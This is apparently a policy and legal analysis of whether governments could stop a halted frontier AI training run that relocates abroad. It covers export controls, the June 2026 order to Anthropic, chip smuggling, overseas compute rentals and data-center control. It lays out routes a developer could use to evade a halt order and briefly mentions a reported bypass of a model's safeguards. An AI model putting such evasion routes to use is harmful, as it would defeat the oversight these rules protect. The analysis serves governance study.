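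In *Morrison v. National Australia Bank* (2010), the Supreme Court applied the presumption that US statutes do not reach conduct abroad. It rejected a claim under US securities law by Australians who had bought an Australian bank's shares in Australia. Under the two-step test in *RJR Nabisco v. European Community* (2016), a judge first asks whether Congress clearly extended the provision abroad. If it did not, the judge identifies the conduct the provision is mainly about and applies the provision only if that conduct took place in the United States. The Court found that the racketeering statute covered some foreign crimes because Congress had extended the laws against those crimes abroad. Private plaintiffs, however, still had to show an injury inside the United States. Each part of a statute may therefore need its own language on foreign conduct.

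A law that only let an agency "halt dangerous AI training" would probably apply only inside the United States, and the agency could not change that by mentioning foreign data centers in its order. To reach the hypothetical developer's Gulf site, Congress would have to state that the ban applies abroad. It would also have to specify which people and companies the ban covers, including foreign subsidiaries if it wanted to cover them. The ban should extend to directing, funding and supplying a run, since an American company can do all of these without owning the chips.

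A careful drafter would add a separate offense for acts inside the country, such as sending weights abroad or operating foreign chips from an American office. If a judge found the language on foreign conduct too vague, the government could still prosecute the domestic acts. The drafter would need to take the same care with the penalties and any right to sue.

The export statute behind the pipeline controls lacked such detail. It covered goods and technology "subject to the jurisdiction of the United States", and the government's lawyers could not agree on whether this included Alsthom's turbine parts. The government lost the Microsoft email case in the appeals court because of the same weakness. The court applied the presumption against foreign reach, and Congress had not yet passed the CLOUD Act.

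American judges would have to apply a clearly worded statute even if it violated international law, although the United States would remain responsible to the state it had wronged. A host state might also argue, though without a settled rule to rely on, that the order was unreasonable because its own interest in the data center was greater. The 1987 *Restatement* treated avoiding unreasonable claims of jurisdiction as a requirement of international law, but the 2018 edition treats reasonableness only as a way for American courts to interpret statutes. Ryngaert agrees that too few states follow the older rule for it to count as customary international law, but thinks that general principles such as proportionality and non-intervention still support it.

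### Why the EU AI Act would miss the training run

The European Union's AI Act has a wide territorial scope, but it regulates products. Under Article 2, it covers any company, wherever it is based, that puts AI systems or general-purpose models on the EU market. It also covers providers and users of AI systems outside the EU when the output is used inside it. An American developer that trains a model in Abu Dhabi and sells it in Germany is therefore covered. Once the model is on the market, the European Commission can require the developer to restrict, withdraw or recall it.

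If the developer instead keeps the model to itself, uses it for research in the Gulf and sends nothing to Europe, neither the market rule nor the output rule applies. Moving the training run into the EU would not bring it within the Act either, because Article 2 also exempts research, testing and development before a model goes on the market. A company could train a dangerous model in France and have no duty under the Act to stop until it prepared to release the model or put it to use.

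This design makes sense for product safety, since European consumers are at risk only from products that reach them. A halt order has a different purpose, and a rule that applies at the point of sale comes too late if the danger comes from the model's existence, its theft or its use inside the company. Lawmakers who wanted to halt training would have to regulate whoever conducts or directs it, and would again need territory or nationality as the basis for jurisdiction.

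### Who could settle the open questions

The US Supreme Court could decide in a single case whether a halt statute covers foreign subsidiaries, but its ruling would not bind a court in Abu Dhabi or Paris. Likewise, the *Sensor* ruling settled what a Dutch company had to do in the Netherlands but left the American regulations in force in the United States.

The ICJ could rule on whether AI risk falls under the protective principle, but only if both states accept its jurisdiction, as France and Turkey did when they agreed to send the *Lotus* case to the ICJ's predecessor. A home state that already controlled the developer's chips, money and executives would have little reason to accept and risk losing.

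The law is more likely to change through what governments do. Customary law would shift if several states banned dangerous training by foreign companies and other states accepted those bans without protest. Ryngaert notes that the "genuine connection" test leaves room for grounds for jurisdiction that nobody recognizes yet. Protests like the European one in 1982 hinder such a change because they show that other states do not accept the claimed jurisdiction as lawful.

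Two governments can agree on jurisdiction without waiting for customary international law to develop. Before American companies install chips in a Gulf data center, the United States and the host state could agree in writing that an American halt order will apply there. The host state would then have consented, so the dispute over subsidiaries and the origin of the chips would matter much less at that site.

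## Do export controls on chips and models reach a project that leaves?

In the pipeline dispute, Washington's claim was weakest for turbine designs that had left the country before it attached any conditions to them. The US Export Administration Regulations (EAR) avoid that problem for AI chips, because the conditions apply before shipment and stay with the chips afterward. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which enforces the EAR, has much less control over model weights. It also has little power over training itself, since the EAR govern what leaves the country and what foreigners receive. A developer that trains a model in Texas with American staff exports nothing, so the government would need some other law to stop the training.

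### How the rules follow an item

A company that wants to send something abroad must first find out whether the EAR cover it. They cover all goods, software and technology in the United States, those of American origin anywhere in the world, and some made abroad. The company then looks up the item's Export Control Classification Number on a list that BIS keeps. Nvidia's best data center chips come under 3A090, and computers containing them under 4A090. The number and the destination usually determine whether the company needs a license, but "catch-all" rules also require one for certain recipients and uses even when the list does not.

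The EAR still apply after an exported item arrives. Suppose the hypothetical developer ships servers to its Gulf site under a license. Sending them to another country would be a re-export, and handing them to a local partner would be an in-country transfer. Either could require a new license, even if no American took part.

A foreign-made product can fall under the EAR if controlled American parts make up enough of its value, usually more than 25 percent. It can also fall under the EAR through the foreign direct product rule, which covers a chip if its maker used specified American technology or software, or if the factory's essential equipment derives from such technology. TSMC makes Nvidia's chips in Taiwan with American machines and design software, so BIS can require a license for a chip that has never been in the United States.

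Cremean (2026) traces this foreign reach to the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, the statute behind the EAR. The AI chip version of the rule applies wherever the chips are sent, and BIS kept that worldwide scope when it revised the chip controls in November 2026, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). The European Communities objected to a similar theory in 1982, but a chip factory that needs American machines has a strong reason to comply anyway.

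A developer that left and designed its own chips would face the same controls when it had them manufactured. Chip makers must presume that certain advanced chips are controlled data center chips, and the November revision gave designers in restricted destinations fewer ways to rebut that presumption.

### Shipping your own servers

An export under the EAR needs no buyer, so a developer that flies its own servers to its own building in Abu Dhabi is exporting them. Not every export needs a license, however. The November revision of the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) formally dropped a worldwide license requirement for AI chips that the bureau had never enforced. It restored an older requirement for three groups of countries, which include China, Russia and most of the Gulf states. It also added Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand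 and Brazil because chips might be diverted from there, but exempted companies with American headquarters if the exporter files reports. The same document restricts remote access by Chinese companies.

Under these rules, a US developer could probably ship its servers to Britain without seeking permission and to Malaysia with some paperwork, but it would need permission to ship them to the Gulf. Moving its headquarters as well could bring more restrictions. A company that moved to Singapore would lose the American exemption there. If it moved to China, it would need a license to receive advanced chips in any country. Greenberg Traurig's *Enforcement Pause Has Limits* (2026) explains that this requirement depends on where a company or its ultimate parent has its headquarters.

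BIS can tighten the rules for one company overnight by sending an is-informed letter, a private notice of a license requirement. Anthropic received one in June. Just Security notes that BIS had often sent such letters to American chip and equipment makers about particular customers in China, sometimes as a first step toward a public rule. A letter to a halted developer could cover exports of its servers to any foreign destination. The developer would probably challenge the letter's legal basis, but in the meantime it would have to leave the servers in place or risk prosecution.

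### The June 2026 order to Anthropic

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on June 9, 2026. Both were the same underlying model, according to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). Fable had strong safeguards and was open to the public, while Mythos had fewer safeguards and went to a small group of trusted partners for defensive cybersecurity work. An administration official said the government had tried and failed to get Anthropic to pause the release, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026). On June 12, Anthropic received an is-informed letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick.

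News Times' *Lutnick’s letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026) quotes a copy of the letter that Bloomberg later obtained. Under its terms, Anthropic would need a license before any export, re-export or in-country transfer of either model "to any destination worldwide or to any ‘foreign person’ wherever located". Lutnick threatened criminal and civil penalties but did not explain why the restrictions were necessary.

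The letter covered people inside the United States through the deemed-export rule, which treats giving a foreign person controlled technology there as an export to that person's home country. A foreign person here means anyone who is neither a US citizen nor a lawful permanent resident. Rozenshtein (2026), in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, points out that such a control could shut out some of the Anthropic researchers needed to fix the problem that worried the government.

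Lutnick cited two legal provisions, according to Cyber Security News' *U.S. Commerce Dept Imposes Export Controls on Anthropic’s Claude Mythos 5* (2026). The first is a section of the 2018 statute that allows interim controls on emerging technology essential to national security. The second is an EAR rule that lets BIS require a license when an item might reach a foreign military intelligence service. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* calls the second choice odd because that rule concerns specific countries, including Russia, China and Venezuela, while the letter applied to foreigners from all countries.

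In *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations to the “Claude Mythos 5* (Office of Rep. Liccardo, 2026), two Democrats and two Republicans in the House of Representatives asked Lutnick what evidence he had of a military intelligence risk. They also asked whether Commerce had skipped the public notice and interagency consultation that the statute requires before the department identifies an emerging technology.

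Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone that night. This may have been more than the law required. Alasdair Phillips-Robins, a former Commerce adviser, wrote that the letter was "so badly drafted it might not restrict API/chatbot access at all", according to Gizmodo's *Feds' Legal Basis for Ban on Anthropic's Most Powerful Models*. API and chatbot customers receive the model's answers, but the model stays on the company's servers.

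BIS has traditionally treated cloud computing as a service outside the EAR, and it stated in 2016 that potential access to technology does not count as releasing it. The government would likely reply that foreigners can train a copycat model on a large number of the original model's answers, a technique known as distillation. Harvard Law Review questions that argument because engineers can also laboriously reconstruct a program's source code from the version a computer runs, yet the deemed-export rule does not cover that version.

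Still, Anthropic did not wait for a court to decide what "export" meant. Because violations can bring prison and heavy fines, a company's lawyers will usually advise the broadest reading of a vague order. A government can therefore use an is-informed letter to stop activity that a judge might later rule it had no power to restrict, at least while the company wants to obey the law.

On June 26 Lutnick allowed Anthropic to supply Mythos to a list of approved organizations, according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). He withdrew all the controls on June 30, and Fable was available again the next day. Baran's *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026) reports that Anthropic had agreed to look for security risks, report malicious activity and work with the government on release procedures for future models. Commerce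 reserved the right to reimpose the license requirement. A week earlier an Anthropic customer, Legion LegalTech, had sued to overturn the order, arguing that it went beyond the 2018 statute (MLex, *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US*, 2026).

The motive is still disputed. The administration official described a security emergency in which another company had found a way around the model's safeguards and the government needed a few weeks to strengthen its own defenses. David Sacks, the former White House AI adviser, said that officials had asked Anthropic to fix the flaw or withdraw the model, and that Anthropic had refused. Anthropic replied that the Amazon researchers' report showed only routine defensive work. Every model Anthropic tested, including the much weaker Claude Haiku 4.5, could reproduce the one working exploit.

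A third explanation is retaliation. The Pentagon had already blacklisted Anthropic, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth publicly celebrated the order, and the government reportedly planned no such controls on comparable models from other companies. The security explanation fits the timing of the withdrawal, which came after Anthropic had trained a new filter that blocked the reported technique in more than 99 percent of cases. But it does not explain why Commerce singled out one company if others' models could do the same things.

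### If the order had been about training

Anthropic had strong reasons to comply in June. It had filed confidentially for a stock market listing a few weeks earlier, at a valuation above $900 billion, and it could switch off the models itself. Because it complied, the case did not test how quickly prosecutors could have stopped a company that left its models running.

The letter also did not address training. Anthropic could have continued to develop Mythos in the United States with citizens and permanent residents, which a halt order would have to forbid. A similar letter would bar the hypothetical developer from sending new weights to its Gulf site. But if the latest weights and lawfully exported chips were already there, continuing the training run would not obviously be an export, a re-export or a transfer. BIS could argue that every code update sent from California was a new export,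 but the run would continue while it disputed such details.

A separate EAR rule lets BIS forbid Americans anywhere in the world to support certain weapons programs and foreign military intelligence services, even if they handle no controlled item. In October 2022 BIS used it to stop Americans from helping advanced Chinese chip factories. Such a ban would still bind an American engineer who had moved to London, but not a British colleague. BIS would have to connect the training run to one of the purposes the rule lists.

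Copies held by outsiders are even harder to control. A letter to the developer notifies only the developer. To restrain a foreign partner that already has the weights, the government would have to send it a separate letter, and the partner would need some reason to fear American penalties.

### The control on weights that BIS never enforced

In January 2025, the Biden administration added model weights to the export control list as entry 4E091, through the Bureau of Industry and Security's *AI Diffusion Rule*. The entry covered unpublished weights of models trained with at least 10²⁶ operations. In the same rule, the Bureau warned cloud companies to look out for certain foreign customers who wanted computing power to train such models. The rule contained exceptions for companies based in the United States and close allies, so a US developer might still have been free to send weights to its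 own site in a friendly country.

Companies had until May 15, 2025 to comply, according to GAO, the audit office of Congress. Two days earlier, the Trump administration announced that it would rescind the package, according to the law firm Pillsbury. The announcement did not itself repeal the regulation, so 4E091 stayed on the books, unenforced, until BIS removed it on November 19, 2026. It was therefore still formally in force when Lutnick wrote to Anthropic, though his letter relied on other provisions.

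Unpublished weights are still subject to the EAR after the repeal, because the regulations cover unpublished software and technology even without a specific entry on the list. BIS can also still add a license requirement by letter. Rozenshtein considers weights the "cleanest fit" for export controls because they are the technology itself, and Harvard Law Review agrees that giving someone access to them is probably a release. The legal case for the June letter was therefore stronger for weights than for chatbot access, although the objections to its military intelligence basis apply to both.

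Without 4E091, BIS no longer gets advance notice of weight transfers. A developer that expects a halt order can now send its weights to most countries without a license until BIS sends a letter requiring one, so the government would have to foresee the transfer to stop it. The government could also turn to the International Emergency Economic Powers Act, the usual basis for asset freezes, but Congress has barred presidents from using that act against "informational materials". Legion's complaint argues that Fable and its answers fall within this exception.

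### Are weights speech?

The broader argument about information and free speech goes back to the 1990s, when people needed a license to post encryption software online because posting it counted as an export. Daniel Bernstein, a mathematics student at Berkeley, sued for the right to publish an encryption program he had written. In *Bernstein v. Department of Justice* (1999), a federal appeals panel held that his source code, the version programmers read and write, was protected speech and that the licensing rules gave officials too much discretion over publication. The court withdrew that opinion to rehear the case with more judges, and the government loosened the rules in the meantime.

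*Junger v. Daley* (2000) is a stronger precedent. Peter Junger, a law professor, wanted to put encryption programs on his course website, and another appeals court held that the First Amendment protects source code because programmers use it to exchange ideas. But the court added that the government may regulate what a program does if the government has a substantial interest and restricts no more speech than necessary.

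The free-speech argument is weaker for weights than for either program. A programmer can learn how an author thinks by reading source code, but can learn almost nothing from billions of numbers without a computer to run them. The *Bernstein* panel expressly limited its ruling to source code. A developer that sends a half-trained model to a rented cluster is also not addressing an audience, so a judge could uphold a license requirement for that transfer without deciding whether weights are ever speech.

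Open publication would be much harder to forbid. A developer that posted its weights for anyone to download would be communicating with the public, and American courts rarely let officials require permission before publication. The EAR largely avoid this conflict by exempting published software and technology. Harvard Law Review suggests that Anthropic might have used this exemption in June. That seems doubtful, because Anthropic had sold access to Fable but had never released the weights. A halted developer could still try to escape the EAR entirely by publishing its model's weights.

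BIS has narrowed the exclusion for published material once before. Since 2020, the EAR have covered certain computer files for making guns even when they are posted online. BIS could write a similar rule for dangerous weights, but it would then have to defend that rule against a much stronger version of Bernstein's First Amendment argument.

### Chips over the longer run

Once the weights have left the country, the home state's remaining leverage under export law is the supply of chips. BIS can refuse licenses for new chips, including those made in Taiwan. It can also make illegally exported chips harder to maintain, because the EAR forbid anyone to use, finance or service an item they know was exported unlawfully. Manufacturing Digital's *Two Charged With Exporting NVIDIA AI Chips to China* reports that Nvidia, commenting on one smuggling case, said diverted products would get "no service,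 support or updates".

Chips keep working without support, though. A data center's machines fail a few at a time, and its operator can strip some for parts. Without new chips, a company racing well-supplied rivals would fall further behind each year, but a halted project with only one interrupted run left to finish may need its existing chips for just a few months. A ban on new supplies would therefore do more to prevent the project's next model than the current one.

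The supply of chips also depends on American politics. In December 2025 President Trump said he would allow sales of Nvidia's H200 chips to China, according to BNN Bloomberg's *How Nvidia’s Jensen Huang got entangled* (2026). The following month, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) replaced the presumption against licenses for certain chip sales to China with case-by-case review, and capped shipments of each product to China and Macau at half the amount sold for use in the United States. Ten months later the bureau tightened the controls on chips in other countries. Because its policy changes this often, the United States can't credibly threaten to deny chips permanently to a country that hosts a fugitive developer.

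Smugglers are another source of chips. In November 2025 federal prosecutors charged four people with sending hundreds of Nvidia chips to China through Malaysia, using a fake real estate business in Florida, according to Bloomberg Government's *US Accuses Four of Smuggling Advanced Nvidia Chips to China* (2025). In March 2026 they charged a co-founder of the server maker Super Micro with diverting servers worth billions of dollars, according to Bloomberg Government's *Super Micro Co-Founder Charged With Smuggling, Departs Board* (2026). If a server with eight chips costs about $350,000, each billion dollars' worth of servers contains more than 20,000 chips.

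If the charges are right, that is far more than the few thousand chips Redwood Research had in mind for a typical smuggling operation, but still a small fraction of the million or so Amazon chips Leicht counted for Anthropic alone. Smuggling could keep a modest project supplied, particularly one that had stopped trying to match the leading developers, but the seller would take a large risk by dealing with a customer that was in the news.

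Manufacturers are supposed to check where their servers go. In Taiwan, a sale of more than eight high-end AI servers requires the company's staff to visit the customer, according to a prosecutors' document cited in PBS's *Taiwan charges 9 over illegal AI server exports to China*. The nine people charged include Nvidia and Super Micro staff, so some of the people evading the checks may work for the companies that carry them out.

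Engineers have proposed checking a chip's location by timing its replies to a server. A trusted server at a known location sends the chip a random number, which the chip signs with a secret key and returns. Signals in optical fiber travel about 200 kilometers per millisecond, so a round trip of 5 milliseconds or less shows that the chip is at most 500 kilometers away. An operator can delay the reply to make the chip seem farther away, but can't make it seem closer. The Chip Security Act, introduced in Congress in May 2025, would require location checks for exported AI chips.

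Such checks would make it much harder to move servers secretly from Texas to Malaysia, but they would not reveal what the chips were calculating. The chips in the hypothetical developer's share of the Gulf data center would pass, because they would be where their license allowed.

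## Can a project rent the computing power it needs abroad?

Most export rules don't apply to a developer that rents chips abroad, because it doesn't have to ship anything. Chinese developers provide the best evidence of how well renting works. The United States has restricted exports of Nvidia's best chips to China since October 2022, and several large Chinese technology companies have reportedly responded by using them in other people's data centers.

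### What Chinese companies rented

Alibaba and ByteDance have trained parts of their latest Qwen and Doubao language models in Southeast Asian countries including Singapore and Malaysia, according to TechSpot's summary of a 2025 Financial Times report. Non-Chinese operators owned the data centers and the Nvidia chips in them, and the Chinese companies signed long leases. More training moved abroad after April 2025, when Washington restricted the H20, a weaker chip that Nvidia had designed for the Chinese market. DeepSeek kept training in China because it had bought enough Nvidia chips before the bans.

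The Wall Street Journal later reported a much bigger plan. According to Tom's Hardware, ByteDance would use about 36,000 Nvidia B200 chips in Malaysia, in a cluster worth around $2.5 billion that Aolani Cloud would own and operate. TechNode Global reported that ByteDance wanted the cluster for research outside China and to serve customers worldwide. ByteDance was also discussing capacity in Indonesia, according to The Decoder. Most of the Malaysian cluster did not yet exist. Aolani's spokesman said the company was operating with about $100 million in hardware, The Standard reported. At the reported price, that would buy about 1,400 of the 36,000 chips.

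Datasection, a former marketing services company, owns B200 chips in a data center near Osaka, Japan, according to Benzinga (2025). The Financial Times, in a passage quoted by Wccftech, reported that one large customer had signed contracts worth more than $1.2 billion for a significant portion of Datasection's 15,000 Blackwell chips (the generation that includes the B200). It identified the customer as Tencent, dealing through a third party. Barron's also named Tencent, citing one unnamed person. Datasection's chief executive would say only "I don't say yes; I don't say no", according to Asianet Newsable. These reports describe access to the chips and don't show that Tencent trained a leading model on them.

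All these accounts rely on unnamed people, and Reuters could not immediately verify the one about ByteDance. But Nvidia lent the Malaysian report some support by defending the arrangement as legal, provided the cluster complied with export controls. US officials also treat the practice as real. In the House Select Committee on the CCP's *Commerce Rule Closes Loophole China Was Exploiting* (2026), the committee's chairman, John Moolenaar, said that China had exploited such loopholes for years. It is therefore fairly safe to conclude that Chinese companies rented advanced chips abroad on a large scale, though the numbers for any one site are less certain.

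A halted US developer could use the same method, and it should not be technically hard. TechSpot reports that tenants in Southeast Asia could run large training jobs with few changes to their software. Arranging the rental would be harder. The Chinese companies had time to negotiate, their own government had not told them to stop, and the operators they rented from were breaking no law. A halted developer would need to find an operator that had thousands of free chips right away and would accept a customer the US government had just ordered to stop.

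### Why renting was legal

ByteDance could not have bought the chips for its own Malaysian data center unless the exporter had a license, because exporters need one to supply Chinese-headquartered companies in any country. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* (2026) confirms that this requirement dates from November 17, 2023. The requirement applied to whoever received the chips, so if a Malaysian company received them and ByteDance only used them over a network, ByteDance's use did not require the exporter to get a license.

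The legal basis for this was BIS's view that cloud computing is a service outside the EAR. BIS stated this view in a January 2009 advisory opinion and reaffirmed it in 2014, according to *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026), by the law firm Wiley. When a customer runs a job on a distant chip, the chip stays where it is and the customer receives only the results. BIS took a similar view of foreigners who used software on an American server, as long as they could not download it and received no code, license key or controlled technology.

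In January 2026 the US House passed the Remote Access Security Act, a bill meant to close this gap, by 369 votes to 22, according to Introl's *BIS Export Policy Shift*. The bill also needed the Senate's approval. When BIS acted in November, it relied on the existing 2018 export statute, Johnson (2026) reports in *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad*. BIS attached the new license requirement to the chips, so it did not have to claim that computing is itself an export. The 2009 opinion therefore survives in part, and the new rule does not cover chips that fall outside the EAR.

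### The remote access rule

The rule took effect on November 19, 2026. Its official purpose is to stop companies from using data centers in third countries to get around the restrictions on chip shipments, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026). An exporter now needs a license to send AI chips to a data center anywhere in the world if it knows that the site will provide significant compute to companies with their headquarters or ultimate parent in Macau or in Country Group D:5, the countries under a US arms embargo, which include China. Under the EAR, "knowledge" includes being aware of a high probability, so an exporter can't avoid the license requirement by not asking who will use the compute. BIS decides each application on its merits.

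A "significant" amount means more than 12,000,000 units of total processing performance (TPP), a measure of how fast chips can calculate. The limit applies to a single data center or to several linked ones. Morrison Foerster says data centers count as linked if their operator networks them to share resources and balance work as a unified whole. An operator therefore can't stay under the limit by splitting a Chinese customer's cluster between two linked data centers.

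The rule also covers chips that arrived before their operator had a Chinese customer. If a data center later starts providing that much compute to a Chinese customer, its owner or operator needs a license, even if they had no part in exporting the chips. Data centers that were already providing this service have 90 days, until February 17, 2027, to obtain a license. If the reports about Tencent are right, this deadline probably applies to Datasection.

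The Bureau of Industry and Security says an operator that misses the deadline will "face future export restrictions". That threat is serious for an operator that plans to buy more Nvidia chips next year, but much weaker for one content with the chips it has. Morrison Foerster also considers some of the bureau's claims about the legal status of earlier arrangements contestable.

The separate license requirement for Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil applies whether or not the customer is Chinese. *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* (Stan, 2026) states that exporters must file monthly reports to use the American exemption from it. Three of these countries appear in the reports about Alibaba and ByteDance. Japan is not on the list, so Datasection can still receive new chips without a license as long as they don't serve a Chinese customer above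 the limit.

### How much computing the threshold allows

BIS calculates TPP by multiplying the number of operations a chip can perform per second, in trillions, by the number of bits in each operation. Nvidia's H100 can perform about 1,979 trillion 8-bit operations per second, which gives it a TPP of roughly 15,800, so about 760 H100s reach the threshold of 12,000,000. A B200 has a TPP of about 36,000, so about 330 of them reach the threshold. They would fill fewer than five of the 500 racks planned for Malaysia, and the whole cluster would have more than 100 times the threshold TPP.

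We can roughly estimate what a customer could train with this much compute by assuming that the chips achieve 40 percent of their rated speed for 16-bit operations, a common format for training.

| Size of training run | 760 H100s | 36,000 B200s |
|---|---|---|
| 10²⁴ operations | 38 days | 9 hours |
| 10²⁵ operations | just over a year | 4 days |
| 10²⁶ operations | about 10 years | 5 weeks |

A customer just under the new threshold could not realistically complete a run of 10²⁶ operations, the size at which BIS's abandoned control on model weights began, so the rule roughly achieves its drafters' aim for the largest runs. But that customer could exceed 10²⁴ operations, the limit in MIRI's draft treaty, in less than six weeks. The threshold will also become less restrictive as developers find ways to train equally good models with fewer operations.

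It is looser still for a halted project, which may have done most of the calculation before the order arrived. Suppose the hypothetical developer had completed nine-tenths of a run of 10²⁵ operations and saved the weights. The remaining 10²⁴ operations would take 760 rented H100s 38 days. A government would therefore need a much lower threshold to stop a halted project from finishing than to prevent a new run.

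The right-hand column also shows that foreign providers could, in principle, rent out enough compute for a very large training run. ByteDance's cluster would have only a few percent as many chips as Amazon was bringing online for Anthropic, though each B200 is considerably faster than a Trainium2. A leading developer also needs chips for experiments and for serving customers, but a halted developer that had given up on customers could use the entire cluster for a single run. Finding a cluster that was already built and not yet leased would be difficult.

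### A halted US developer as the customer

Suppose the hypothetical developer leases 20,000 chips from a Malaysian operator the week after the halt order. The remote access rule does not apply to a lease of any size, because the developer and its parent are headquartered in the United States. If the chips are already in Malaysia, the separate requirement for that country does not apply either, because the lease involves no shipment.

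If the operator had to order more chips, the developer's nationality might help it get them. Morrison Foerster says the American exemption covers end users as well as the companies that take delivery. The exporter could therefore argue that chips for a US developer need no license. It would still have to report the shipment, which might alert BIS but would not stop the delivery.

The developer would still be violating the halt order, and its home state could punish it. But the remote access rule would not require the operator to refuse the developer's business, so the US government would need to issue a further order. The quickest option would be to send is-informed letters to the operator and its chip suppliers, requiring a license for any chips used to serve the developer. BIS could also amend the rule to treat developers under a halt order like companies headquartered in China. The amendment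 could take effect quickly, since the November rule took effect on publication, with public comments to follow.

Such an amendment could reuse much of the existing text. An operator that began to serve a halted developer would need a license regardless of when its chips had arrived, and connected sites would count together. The drafters would have to lower the threshold and leave out the exemption for US-headquartered companies. They would also have to define the developer broadly enough to include successor companies and anyone continuing the halted run from its saved weights. If the founders registered a new company in Singapore, for example, it would have neither the old name nor a Chinese headquarters.

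Some host governments might discourage such leases. The November rule warns that countries that tolerate evasion may face import restrictions or lose their status in the US export control system. Singapore's ministries responded that they "do not condone" companies using links with Singapore to circumvent other countries' laws, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. Extends Advanced Computing Controls to Data Centers Worldwide* (2026). A lease that breached a halt order might count as such circumvention, but the ministries were talking about export controls, and a government can decline to condone a practice without stopping it.

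The developer could try to avoid American rules altogether by renting chips that contain no controlled US technology. Chinese companies had a much stronger reason to do so, but according to TechSpot, they still preferred Nvidia's chips for training in 2025, mainly because Nvidia's software was more mature. They increasingly used Chinese chips to run finished models.

### Knowing who the customer is

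These orders would work only if the operator knew it was renting to a halted developer. Know-your-customer rules have long required banks to verify who their clients are and who really owns them, and governments have started to apply the idea to computing. Under the November rule, data centers and chip exporters are expected to check whether persons in China or the other listed countries directly or indirectly own or control a customer. The January 2026 rule on sales of H200 chips requires the receiving company to screen out unauthorized remote users, according to the Federal Register. In 2024, BIS proposed that US cloud companies verify the identity of foreign customers and report certain large training runs by them.

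All three measures screen for foreign customers or for parties already under export restrictions. A US developer that gave its real name and address would probably pass. To enforce a halt order, the government would have to make operators check domestic customers too, against a list of halted developers. This would cost little and would catch a developer that signed the lease itself.

A developer that expected the check would use an intermediary, as Tencent reportedly did in Japan. Even when purchases are very large, it can be unclear who ends up with the chips. US officials suspect Megaspeed, a Singapore company, of passing on Nvidia chips. Johnson cites reports of $12 billion in deals between Megaspeed and Nvidia, with some of the chips possibly going to China.

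An ownership check could also fail without any intermediary. If a few researchers quit the halted developer, took a copy of the weights, and started a company with their own money, its ownership records might show no link to the developer. To the operator, it would look like many other young AI companies that want a lot of chips.

Operators would therefore have to report what their customers do as well as who they are. Heim and colleagues found that billing records and basic technical data would probably be enough to reveal a large run. If operators reported every run above a certain size, a government could look for runs it could not match to a known project. It could then ask the customer where the starting weights came from.

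The remote access rule already requires some judgment about how customers use computing power, because it exempts commercial recommender systems, such as those that choose products for online shoppers. An operator that relies on this exemption has to know whether a Chinese customer is training a recommender or a language model. It could also use that knowledge when it suspects that a customer is continuing a halted run, although a customer willing to break a halt order would presumably also lie about its work.

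The home state can impose reporting duties on American cloud companies directly. For foreign operators, it could make reporting a condition of new chip licenses, but this would not cover chips that arrived earlier without that condition. A monthly report might also reach the government weeks after a run had ended, since a developer using a cluster like the one ByteDance wanted in Malaysia could complete a run of 10²⁵ operations in four days. Operators would therefore need to notify the government before a large run began, and hold the job until they had checked the customer.

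## Who controls a data center that a foreign company runs?

A cloud operator that can hold a customer's job can also end it, usually from an office on another continent. At the hypothetical developer's Gulf site, a US hyperscaler runs American chips in a building in the UAE. The Emirati government can send police to the building, while the US government can give orders to the hyperscaler and the chipmaker.

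### Three layers of control

In *AI Compute Sovereignty*, Hawkins, Lehdonvirta and Wu judge how independent a country is by how much of its AI computing is on its territory, the nationality of the companies that own the data centers, and the nationality of the companies that supply the chips. The same information helps show which government could switch off what.

The state where the data center is located can use force. Its police can cut the electricity or remove the servers without the operator's cooperation, though cutting the power also interrupts service to every other customer at the site.

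The operator's home state has to act through the company. The state can order headquarters to disable the customer's logins, shut down the machines the customer is using and lock the stored files, including the saved weights. Such an order can target a single customer, and it works even on chips that arrived years ago without conditions. But it fails if the company refuses or if local staff reverse what headquarters has done.

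The chip maker's home state has the slowest method of control, because cutting off new chips does not stop the ones already delivered. In November 2026 the United States blacklisted Megaspeed, a Singapore company it suspected of passing on Nvidia chips. Megaspeed now needs approval for American exports and will probably not get it, according to Reuters' *US blacklists Megaspeed cloud company linked to Nvidia scandal* (2026). The blacklisting does not switch off any chips Megaspeed already has.

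A chip maker can also set its own terms. Nvidia reportedly told foreign cloud providers to get at least 51 percent of their revenue from outside China (Udinmwen, 2026, *Nvidia targets China's AI workarounds by imposing strict limits*). It could presumably also require them to turn away halted developers, and an operator waiting for its next chip delivery would have good reason to agree.

Hawkins and colleagues counted the data center regions of nine large cloud companies, which have roughly 70 percent of the world market. They found AI chips in 132 regions across 33 countries, including 26 regions in the United States (ITPro, *So much for data sovereignty*). American companies ran 87 of the 132 (The Decoder, *African and South American countries are almost entirely excluded from global AI*), so even if they ran all 26 regions in the United States, they ran at least 61 of the 106 abroad. American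 chip makers supplied over 95 percent of AI chips (Voronoi, *The World's AI Compute Hubs*).

These counts treat a region with a few hundred chips the same as one with tens of thousands. They also leave out smaller operators like Datasection and Aolani, which a halted developer might find easier to persuade.

### How much foreign computing American companies run

Richardson and colleagues tried to measure operators' nationality more broadly and to account for size. In the second and third quarters of 2024, they asked Perplexity, an AI search tool, whether each of 193 countries had any "sovereign compute projects", such as data centers, supercomputers or partnerships with large companies. Where that gave no clear result, they searched Google and industry databases by hand. After checking every entry against the original news reports, government announcements and industry documents, they had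 a list of 775 existing or planned projects in 123 countries, worth $360 billion in total.

They counted a company as an operator if it ran the data center or provided cloud services there, but not if it only supplied money or hardware. They started from a list of well-known firms, including Amazon, Microsoft, Huawei and the French company OVH, then checked each case.

| Operator | Share of projects | Share of investment value | Share of AI projects | Share of AI investment value |
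|---|---|---|---|---|
| American | 18% | 48% | 27% | 56% |
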